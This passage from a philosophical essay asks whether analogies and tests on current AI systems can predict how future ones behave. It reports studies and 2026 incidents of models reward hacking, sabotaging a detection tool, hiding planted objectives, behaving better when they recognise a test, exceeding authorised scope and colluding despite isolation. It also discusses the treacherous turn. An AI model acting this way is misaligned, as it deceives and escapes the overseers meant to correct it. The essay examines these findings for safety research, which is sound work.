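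Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program quit early in a way that the testing software records as a pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

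The same team found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every task. Neither evolution nor breeding has an equivalent. A breeder, for example, can't explain to a dog that biting is acceptable only during an exercise.

OpenAI researchers reported another remedy in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found patterns of activity inside a misaligned model that matched morally dubious characters in its training text, and they restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

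These experiments support the modest version of the analogy, that rewarding one result can produce motives or habits nobody intended. They don't support the stronger claim that developers will be unable to find or correct those motives and habits. The researchers did both, although later models may be harder to correct. The cause also looks different from the one that led humans to use contraception. Human desires stayed much the same while new inventions separated them from reproduction, whereas these models seem to have taken on a whole character from a narrow sample of its behaviour.

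One of Anthropic's results does fit Bensinger's complaint about superficial corrections. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the cheating model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on some tasks where it had to act on its own, so chatting with it would not have revealed the problem.

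## Whether tests on today's AI systems bring future ones within experience

Researchers who train a model to cheat and then watch what else changes usually hope to learn about more capable future systems. Today's models might bring those systems within experience by serving as an intermediate case, as the moon did in Philo's answer to Cleanthes. But they are informative only if they work like the future systems in the respects that matter, and nobody can check that directly until those systems exist.

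### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel described the general difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Toxicologists feed a chemical to rats because it would be wrong to feed it to people. To apply the result to people, they have to know that the chemical acts in people much as it does in rats. But if they already knew how it acts in people, they wouldn't need to test it on rats, a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

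One way to avoid this problem is to assume that the stand-in and the target are alike until someone finds a difference. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that extrapolation would then be easiest to justify where people know least.

Steel's remedy is to compare only part of the process. Researchers work out the stages by which the cause produces its effect in the stand-in. They then compare the stand-in with the target at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. If possible, they choose a late stage that every route to the outcome passes through, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

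His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that it does in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. To find out whether people are more like rats or mice, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase is similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and people don't. Researchers also found the same kind of mutation in rats and in human cells grown in a dish. They could conclude, without giving aflatoxin to anyone, that rats were the better guide to its effect on people.

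Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle. Scientists learned that people resemble rats at these stages by studying people or their cells, which in their view made the rat studies redundant. That seems too strong. Cells in a dish can show that the poison damages human DNA in a certain way, but they can't show that the damage leads to a tumour in a living body. The rat studies showed that it does in rats, and the human cells gave scientists a reason to think the same was true of people.

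Their objection that researchers may watch the wrong stage is harder to answer. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats seemed to lead to sudden death. But in a trial with 1,827 patients, two of these drugs killed people by a route that nobody had suspected. Of the patients who took either drug, 4.5% died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo.

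In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) adds that Steel's remedy works better for explaining what has already happened than for predicting something new. People had already eaten aflatoxin, and some had cancer. But officials who want to hand out mosquito nets in a region that has never had them have no such evidence. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them properly, and people in some places might use them for fishing instead. Khosrowi suggests trying the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a free net, although they may not answer accurately.

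Future AI systems are harder to predict than the effect of mosquito nets in a new region, because researchers can already study the region's mosquitoes and residents. Even the black holes that physicists imitate with fluids already exist, but nobody can sample an AI system before it is trained. Researchers can only compare existing models and see whether a result still holds as models become more capable. They can then use each new model to test what they inferred from the previous one.

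### What animal tests miss

Medical researchers have used animals as stand-ins for people for more than a century. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, followed 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% gained approval.

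The same researchers found 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people. The two figures are compatible because agreement can be measured only for treatments that were later tried in people, and a treatment can do some good in a study without being safe or useful enough to approve.

In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) favours replacing animal tests but warns against treating the 5% as a direct measure of how often they mislead. Companies also abandon treatments because money runs out or manufacturing proves difficult. A success rate also depends on what counts as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports on 83 drugs for acute injuries that went from small rodents to human trials. Of these, 3 were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury in question, while 29 had approval for some other use.

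Sueur's stronger argument against the animal models themselves is that more rigorous experiments tend to find smaller benefits. Some models also matched patients poorly. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although stroke patients are typically elderly and have other illnesses. Approval rates also varied by disease. Regulators approved none of 16 treatments for mental health disorders, 1% of those for circulatory diseases and 20% of those for cancer, though the cancer figure comes from only 15 treatments. There is no single answer to how well animals predict results in people, and there may be none for how well present AI systems predict future ones.

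An average also doesn't show how badly a single case can go. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that strongly stimulates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. It had caused no obvious severe effects in monkeys. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six volunteers developed a life-threatening immune reaction and went into intensive care. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

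The monkeys had looked like a good match. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later reported that the outer part of the receptor was identical to the human version in the 25 monkeys sequenced. The important difference was probably in the cells that carry the receptor. According to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, certain immune cells lose the receptor as they mature in macaques but keep it in people, which might explain why the monkeys did not react. This may not be the full explanation, since *Living in LALA land* describes another part of the antibody whose role people seem to have underestimated. Steel's method would have helped only if someone had thought to compare those mature cells.

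The monkeys did release low levels of the same signalling chemicals that made the volunteers ill, a faint warning that the review *TGN1412* treats as a reason for more caution. Laboratory mice were even less suitable, because the clean conditions that made the laboratory easy to control also kept them from ever developing the mature cells whose reaction the test needed to detect.

### Models trained to have a fault

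AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biology. A geneticist might breed mice with a particular disease to study it. Similarly, AI researchers deliberately train a model to have a known fault, so they can check whether a method of inspection finds it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test of whether investigators could find a language model's hidden objective. During training, a separate program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. The researchers invented a list of quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model to exploit these quirks and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal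 workings and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send it messages, did not.

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues extended this work in *AuditBench* (2026) with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They had an AI agent investigate the models, and its success depended heavily on how the researchers had produced the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

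Sheshadri and colleagues found that the origin of a fault affects detection, which makes it harder to extrapolate from planted faults to accidental ones. In Steel's terms, origin is a stage where the two are likely to differ. An inspection method that finds planted faults may therefore miss accidental ones. The experiments in which models learned to cheat and then misbehaved more widely are closer to the natural case, because nobody trained the wider misbehaviour directly, although the researchers arranged the opportunity to cheat.

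A testing method's failure on today's AI systems is better evidence about future systems than its success. If a team that can only send messages to a 2025 model misses a fault in it, the team has little reason to expect to find a similar fault in a model that is better at hiding it. This inference doesn't require the two models to be alike in other ways. Trott similarly argues that aflatoxin's effect in rats might be a minimum for its effect in people, because human cells showed more of the DNA damage than rat cells did.

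### The comparison with ape language

By planting a fault in a model, researchers can show that it is able to hide something when trained to, but not whether ordinary models scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

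Washoe, a famous chimpanzee, learned many signs from American Sign Language. When she saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird", which some people took for a new compound word. She may just have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was making sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he saw that the teachers had often prompted Nim by signing first, and in 1979 he published a much more sceptical account.

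Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming has similar weaknesses. They argue that it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions, and has no strong theory of what scheming is. Researchers also describe models in words normally used for human motives. Suppose a researcher tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and the model switches off a program that monitors it. The model might be scheming or just following the instruction. To tell which, the researcher would at least have to run the same scenario many times without the instruction.

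The comparison is mainly between two groups of researchers, not between apes and AI systems. It therefore meets Hesse's causal condition fairly well, because eager observers without controls are likely to read too much into behaviour whether they are watching a chimpanzee or a program. The comparison doesn't show that AI systems never scheme. AI researchers also have an advantage over Terrace, because they can run one model thousands of times and change a single sentence of its instructions. Terrace had only one Nim and couldn't start again with him.

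### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority in ways nobody had scripted. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

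Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests its staff had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These incidents answer part of the ape-language criticism, because the fact that agents broke into real organisations doesn't depend on what we think was going on inside them. The incidents show that AI agents can exceed their authority, even in large numbers at once.

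They are weaker evidence about motives. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored, which looks more like reward hacking than an attempt to gain power. When developers accidentally connect a test to real systems, an agent might also mistake a real organisation for part of the exercise. That would be dangerous, but the agent could do it without any hidden aim.

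A more capable system might understand the limits of its authority better, or it might be better at getting around them. Researchers can begin to study this by giving successive models the same test. In September, The Next Web reported such a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, in a simulated environment. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, completed attacks that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who expected Astra to match Sol's rate would have been wrong by a factor of more than four. However, the institute counted completed attacks, so some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness.

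Following Steel, developers could look for a stage that every harmful act has to pass through. A system can affect the outside world only by sending something out of the computers it runs on, so developers can monitor that boundary without understanding the system's motives. As with the heart drugs, monitoring one stage helps only if there is no way around it. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart in July, but they still found a way to communicate.

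### When a system recognises a test

An AI system that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which is the main obstacle to treating tests as experience of how the system will act elsewhere. Toxicologists don't face this problem when they test aflatoxin on rats, because a rat digests it the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each was to be a test. If we pick one transcript of each kind at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

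Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, as Bronson Schoen and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it took fewer covert actions when it believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

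Steel also discusses interventions that change the relationship people are relying on. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But farmers had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners started renting machines instead of hiring poorer neighbours. A forecast based on how the village worked before the project would have missed this. Developers can cause a similar change when they train a model to pass a test. Before the training, good results on the test may have gone with good behaviour elsewhere, but they needn't afterwards.

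Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by basing them on real conversations. They can also try to interfere with a model's ability to recognise them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers weakened patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, and the model sometimes behaved worse. If the researchers found the right patterns, this gives a rough idea of how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests.

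### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system that behaves well in every test so that its developers will release it. Once it is too strong to stop, it pursues its real aims. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Danaher argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that this idea resembles a well-known defence of belief in God.

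Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not permit suffering that serves no greater good. They give examples of suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably is pointless. Sceptical theists reject this inference, arguing that humans understand too little of reality and morality to know what reasons God might have.

Bostrom's critics make a similar inference when they propose testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well. They conclude that its intentions are good because they appear good. Bostrom blocks this inference by supposing that the AI can plan much further ahead than its testers. Danaher notes that the two cases differ, since God is supposed to be unlimited in power and knowledge, and the theist explains away apparent evil while Bostrom explains away apparent good.

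Both replies can justify too much doubt. If apparently pointless suffering may always serve a greater good, a sceptical theist who finds an injured child in a forest can't be sure that helping the child is right. If AI systems may have hidden aims, we face similar doubt in dealing with them. Bostrom says that a system might deliberately fail difficult tests to hide its abilities, so poor results are no more reassuring than good behaviour. Danaher suggests that on this reasoning even Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, might have been waiting to act on hidden aims.

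Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to treat this as absurd and conclude that Bostrom's idea needs revising, in which case careful testing regains its value. The other is to accept the idea and worry even more than Bostrom does, perhaps enough to shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He thinks people first need to settle whether a scenario should count merely because it is possible or only if it is reasonably probable.

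Kaj Sotala replied that people know enough about how existing systems work to be confident that none has reached this point. In a later summary for IEET, Danaher conceded that he had pushed the argument too far, but he still doubted that anyone would recognise the moment when a system first thought of deceiving its developers. Sotala's reply is weaker now than when he made it, because engineers understood Watson much better than anyone understands today's large neural networks. It still holds for any system that can be shown to be too limited to keep up a deception.

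Danaher is less convincing when he suggests that the treacherous turn is a restricted version of Hume's scepticism about induction. Hume's doubt applies equally to every expectation and gives no particular reason to think the sun won't rise. A system that gains something by passing a test, however, would have a particular reason to behave differently during it. An employer who doubts that a job applicant is always as polite as in the interview isn't a sceptic about induction. The experiments on test recognition also make a treacherous turn less fanciful than it was when Danaher wrote, although they don't show that any model has a long-term plan.

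Hidden aims need not make good behaviour worthless as evidence, either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has hidden aims, and that such a system would give itself away in 1% of tests, independently each time. A system without hidden aims never misbehaves. After 300 tests with no misbehaviour, the probability of hidden aims is

(0.10 × 0.99³⁰⁰) / (0.10 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.90) ≈ 0.005,

or about half a percent. Now suppose that half of the systems with hidden aims would recognise every test and never give themselves away. The same 300 tests then reduce the probability only to about 5.5%, and no number of further tests of that kind could bring it below about 5.3%.

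The remaining risk comes entirely from systems that never slip, and developers need a different kind of evidence to reduce it. They could inspect a system's internal workings, or look for signs of the same aims in less capable predecessors that could not yet hide them reliably. Bostrom considers inspection and replies that a clever enough AI would expect surveillance and adjust its thinking. That is possible, but it assumes that the system can also control its own internal activity, and researchers can test how well present models do this. Sceptical theists have no comparable way to find out whether God has hidden reasons.

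## How well analogies have predicted new cases

With a good record of forecasts made by analogy, we could check how often they come true as well as judge the reasoning behind each one. Researchers have built a small record for strikes, takeovers and government schemes. A few forecasts about advanced AI are also old enough to examine, but most either concern events that haven't happened yet or are too vague to be right or wrong.

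### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended. In one, two neighbouring countries had moved troops to their border, and the downstream country was threatening to bomb the upstream country's new dam. Others involved a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover, and artists who had occupied a gallery. The experts read a description of up to two pages and picked an outcome from a list of three to six. The researchers disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded eight responses from people who recognised them.

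Some experts simply made a prediction. Others first listed similar conflicts they knew about, rated how similar each one was from 0 to 10, and said which outcome on the list best matched how it had ended. The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast. Their working paper of 2004 gives these averages across the eight conflicts:

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
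|---|---|
| Picking at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Experts who thought of two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who recalled several analogies did better, but each forecast used only the analogy the expert rated most similar. Having several to choose from may have helped them find a good match, or they may have known more to begin with. The researchers didn't assign experts to methods at random, and they counted those who could think of no analogy as unaided. When they instead chose the outcome that the most analogies supported, accuracy was only 40%.

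Long experience as a conflict specialist didn't improve the forecasts. Experts seemed to do better when they had direct experience of the earlier conflict. Of those forecasts, 49% were correct, compared with 37% when the expert knew the conflict only from other people's accounts. In 22 cases, experts predicted something their analogies didn't imply. They were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time.

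These are useful gains over guessing, but more than half of the structured forecasts were wrong, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Analogies hardly helped with the takeover. None of the eight unaided forecasts was correct, and only one of the twelve structured ones was, so picking at random would have worked better.

Role-playing a conflict may forecast its outcome better than recalling similar conflicts. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, Green had earlier found that a form of role playing reduced forecasting error by 47%. Structured analogies reduced it by 21% compared with unaided judgement, though the two figures come from different studies.

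### Later tests of the method

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested a simpler version on two government schemes in an EU country. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts forecast the results unaided, while another twenty recalled analogies before forecasting.

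The average error was 8.4% smaller with analogies, but this improvement came entirely from one question, about how many weeks it would take half the eligible students to join. Across the other four questions, the average error was about 11% larger with analogies. Five experts who pooled their analogies after dinner in a restaurant had less than half the error of the unaided experts, but they were the only such group, and all of them had a high level of expertise.

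Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami (2019) reported in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* that analogies improved forecasts about a disguised space mission. They cite a review by Armstrong and Green in which structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40% across ten comparisons. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) found in *Superforecasting reality check* that training in structured analogies improved forecasting.

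These results support the same conclusion, but they come from a small group of researchers. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos is an author of all three later studies, and Green and Armstrong thank someone of that name for taking part in their experiment. Tests by researchers with no connection to the method would be more convincing.

### Cotra's date from the brain

Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as the writer Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*. Her 2020 forecast used biology to estimate how much computation developers would need to build it.

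Cotra used several biological quantities to guess how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Some guesses used the total computation in a human lifetime or in evolution. For others, she started from the computing power of the brain and estimated how much training a comparable network would need, which depended on whether it had to learn to plan over seconds or over years. She then weighted the guesses and combined them.

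She then projected how much computation developers would have, based on their budgets, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computation a task needs helps as much as doubling the hardware, so she could combine all three into a single measure of "effective" computation. Her forecast was the date when this supply would meet the requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives her median date as 2050, while Alexander gives 2053.

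A simplified version of the calculation shows which numbers matter. If the supply has to grow by a factor of 10ᵏ, and it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

k / log₁₀ g.

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. If AGI required 10³⁵, it would take 10¹² times as many (k = 12). If the supply of computation grew by a factor of 3.6 each year, reaching that level would take about 22 years. Cotra's dates were later partly because she expected growth to slow.

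In 2021 Yudkowsky objected that biological comparisons like these don't constrain the answer, because a brain and an AI may work so differently that we can learn little about one from the computation the other uses. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation obsolete.

The simplified formula supports his complaint about the comparison. With the same growth rate, it gives a date around 2022 for the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ operations and around 2052 for the evolutionary figure of 10⁴¹.

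Earlier forecasts based on the brain also varied widely. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. The 2010 prediction was wrong, and the other dates have not passed.

### Which of Cotra's inputs held up

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened over the next few years. He uses a 2025 review by John Crox that draws on data from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas the later estimate was about 200%. Correcting this and some smaller errors raises the annual growth in effective computation from a factor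 of 3.6 to about 10.7, and shortens the wait in the simplified formula from 22 years to 12.

Cotra based her estimate of progress in algorithms on an analogy. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which by 2019 could match a 2012 program's performance with about 44 times less computation, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She assumed a lower rate for her estimate, partly because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow test, but not on improving an AI that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve at very different rates on different tasks, and faster on hard tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned that she had studied this input least.

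Alexander gives the biological comparison too much credit when he says her general approach has held up well. He says putting Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives a date of about 2030, close to many current forecasts. But *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates Davidson's model with Epoch's data, finds that faster growth alone moves the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034.

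The update reaches about 2030 by also lowering the computing requirement to roughly a five-thousandth of the original figure, which Davidson had estimated using Cotra's method. It bases the new figure on how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate, so part of the improvement comes from relying less on biology.

Alexander also argues that Cotra's highest and lowest guesses cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible guess. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that an absurd guess should make us doubt the process that produced it. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary guess comes from nematode worms, which have little to do with how human intelligence evolved. The critic imagines an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the return of Christ and a visit from generous aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister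 would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

Multiplying rough estimates can work when each is nearly right. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of 2, in independent directions, the typical error in the result is

2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

But if one input is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the small errors in the others are very unlikely to offset it. The critic therefore has a good case against averaging guesses that have no clear connection to AI.

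We can check Cotra's inputs, but not yet the date she predicted. Alexander calls that date about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. Yudkowsky's prediction is harder to check because he said that AGI would probably come sooner without giving a date. Opinion has since moved toward his view. His critics and defenders disagree about whether the reasoning models of 2024, which do more computation before answering, count as the new kind of method he expected.

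Forecasters who start from present AI systems can make similar mistakes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her predictions about software engineering from that January already felt much too conservative.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky had already debated the value of past patterns with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson argued from the history of economic growth, in which the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. If another transition sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson expected the gains to be spread among many competitors, as they had been before.

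Yudkowsky thought these transitions were a poor guide because human brains had stayed much the same throughout, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. He thought a single project might therefore overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

Hanson's pattern included only two transitions, and he couldn't show that whatever caused them would cause another. Yudkowsky offered a causal explanation, but nobody had ever observed the process he described. His conclusion also depended on how quickly each improvement would make the next one easier, which was hard to estimate.

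Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted that his transition would have happened by now, so the lack of an economic explosion doesn't refute either of them. Several companies have stayed close to one another at the frontier of AI, which fits Hanson's view better. But Yudkowsky was describing what would happen once AI could largely improve itself, so this is weak evidence against him. Hanson also thought that computer simulations of scanned human brains would probably reach human level before other kinds of AI. Language models have made far more progress than those simulations, but this doesn't settle which will reach human level first.

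### What the record leaves out

People are more likely to retell an analogy that worked. Green and Armstrong repeat a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was developing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and the story would have been much less memorable if it had taken two.

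Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasts by analogy come true, and people retell 12 of the successes but only 4 of the 80 failures. Anyone who relied on those stories would think analogies were right 75% of the time. Critics can create the opposite impression by collecting failures. Philosophers discuss Galileo's mountains and Stoney's musical atoms because they illustrate points about reasoning, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often analogies succeed.

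Green and Armstrong avoided this bias by counting failures as well as successes, but they suspect that forecasters introduce another by stopping once they find an analogy that supports what they already think. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine after judging the port of Milford Haven, in Wales, the best comparison. Researchers objected that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Officials had relied on one case, though they may not have made up their minds beforehand. If a forecaster does choose an analogy to fit an existing view, a correct forecast is better evidence of the forecaster's judgement than of the analogy's value.

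The tested conflicts were also of familiar kinds. Experts already knew about other strikes and takeovers, and Green and Armstrong could list the possible outcomes in advance. Nobody could be confident that a similar list of outcomes for superintelligence was complete.

Using these experiments to judge analogies about AI is itself an argument from analogy, so it also has to meet Hesse's causal condition. Past conflicts probably helped the experts because unions, companies and governments often respond to similar pressures in similar ways. Those pressures would still matter in predicting how a government will react to a rival's AI programme, or whether companies will accept inspections. The experiments give much less reason to think we can predict what an AI system will want by comparing it with a gorilla or a dog.

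## What to believe and do if no analogy can be trusted

If the Humean objection succeeds, we can learn nothing about how advanced AI would behave by comparing it with gorillas, dogs or electricity. Companies would still have to decide whether to build it, and governments whether to let them. A jury that isn't sure of someone's guilt must acquit, but there is no agreed rule for what to do when in doubt about AI. Some people who accept the objection would favor building it, and others would favor holding back.

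### Hume's mitigated scepticism

Hume faced a more general version of the problem in *Of the academical or sceptical philosophy*, the last section of the *Enquiry*. He discusses the Pyrrhonians, ancient sceptics who tried not to assent to any claim. He thinks that refuting them by argument is difficult, if not impossible, but that nobody can live as they recommend. If everyone did, he says, all conversation and action would stop until people died of want. He concludes that people "must act and reason and believe" without being able to justify the foundations of what they do.

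Hume prefers a milder doubt, which he calls mitigated scepticism. Part of it is modesty. He says most people see only one side of a question and find hesitation so uncomfortable that they escape it by insisting on their opinion. He thinks a little Pyrrhonism would do them good, and this is sound advice for anyone who is certain that AI will or won't kill us all.

Hume also wants to limit the subjects people inquire into. He says good judgement avoids "all distant and high enquiries" and keeps to common life, leaving the rest to poets, orators, priests and politicians. He argues that we can hardly expect to settle the origin of worlds when we can't give a satisfactory reason for believing that a stone will fall, even after a thousand experiments.

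People can leave the origin of worlds unsettled forever without harm, but a minister deciding whether to license a new AI system can't leave that question open in the same way. Doing nothing stops the project if the law requires a licence and lets it go ahead if the law doesn't.

Hume wouldn't have wanted the minister to declare the whole subject hopeless, either. Near the start of the *Enquiry*, he says that giving up the study of the mind at once would be "more rash, precipitate, and dogmatical" than even the boldest philosophy. He decides where inquiry should stop by examining what human faculties can do and comparing them with the subject. For AI, this would leave the minister plenty to study, including how companies respond to fines and how existing models behave in tests. But the minister would also like to know what a superintelligence would want, and on that question mitigated scepticism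 offers only a warning against confidence. That warning is enough for someone whose question can wait, but the minister also needs a rule for acting in the meantime.

### Cowen's plunge

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical new technology. When the printing press was new, nobody had any real idea that it would bring the scientific revolution and the writings of Hitler and Lenin. As a rule, he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also thinks that long discussions of the future make people too gloomy, because destruction is easier to describe than how everything else might fit together.

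Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answers that Americans can't keep things as they are. They have lived through decades of physical safety without radical technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever they do about AI. Since they will face deep uncertainty anyway, he argues, they should at least gain something from it. He sees immense benefits in making intelligence more freely available, no prospect of international cooperation, and no case for waiting while China builds its own systems. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports AI safety work and has funded some of it.

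Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). He accuses Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth, he argues, we would have no idea what it would do, but we would be foolish to conclude that it was safe.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't unless someone gives strong evidence that it will. One could support this by listing a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe out humanity. But one could also list about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species arose and, according to Alexander, wiped out its predecessor. His account is too simple, since some of these species coexisted for hundreds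 of thousands of years, but his point requires only that people can find competing reference classes and have no obvious way to choose between them.

Or perhaps Cowen means that there are many possible futures, so each is improbable. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists or long dead, and with a hundred such stories, the one in which they kill everybody seems to get only 1%. But that number depends on how finely we divide the stories, as Mill's calculation depended on how he divided properties. An outcome can also be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. If there are 20 mutually exclusive ways for people to lose control of AI, each with a probability of 1%, the probability that they lose control is 20%.

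Alexander's charge is fair against Cowen's remark that the risk of extinction "should not impress you very much". It is less fair against Cowen's case for going ahead, which rests mainly on the claim that the alternative is no safer, a claim Alexander hardly answers. But Cowen's case needs several forecasts, including that cooperation will fail and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, and he can't make these and be agnostic about everything else that AI might do. *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human* (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) says in its introduction that AI "can usher in an age of flourishing", but this claims only that flourishing is possible, and extinction is possible too.

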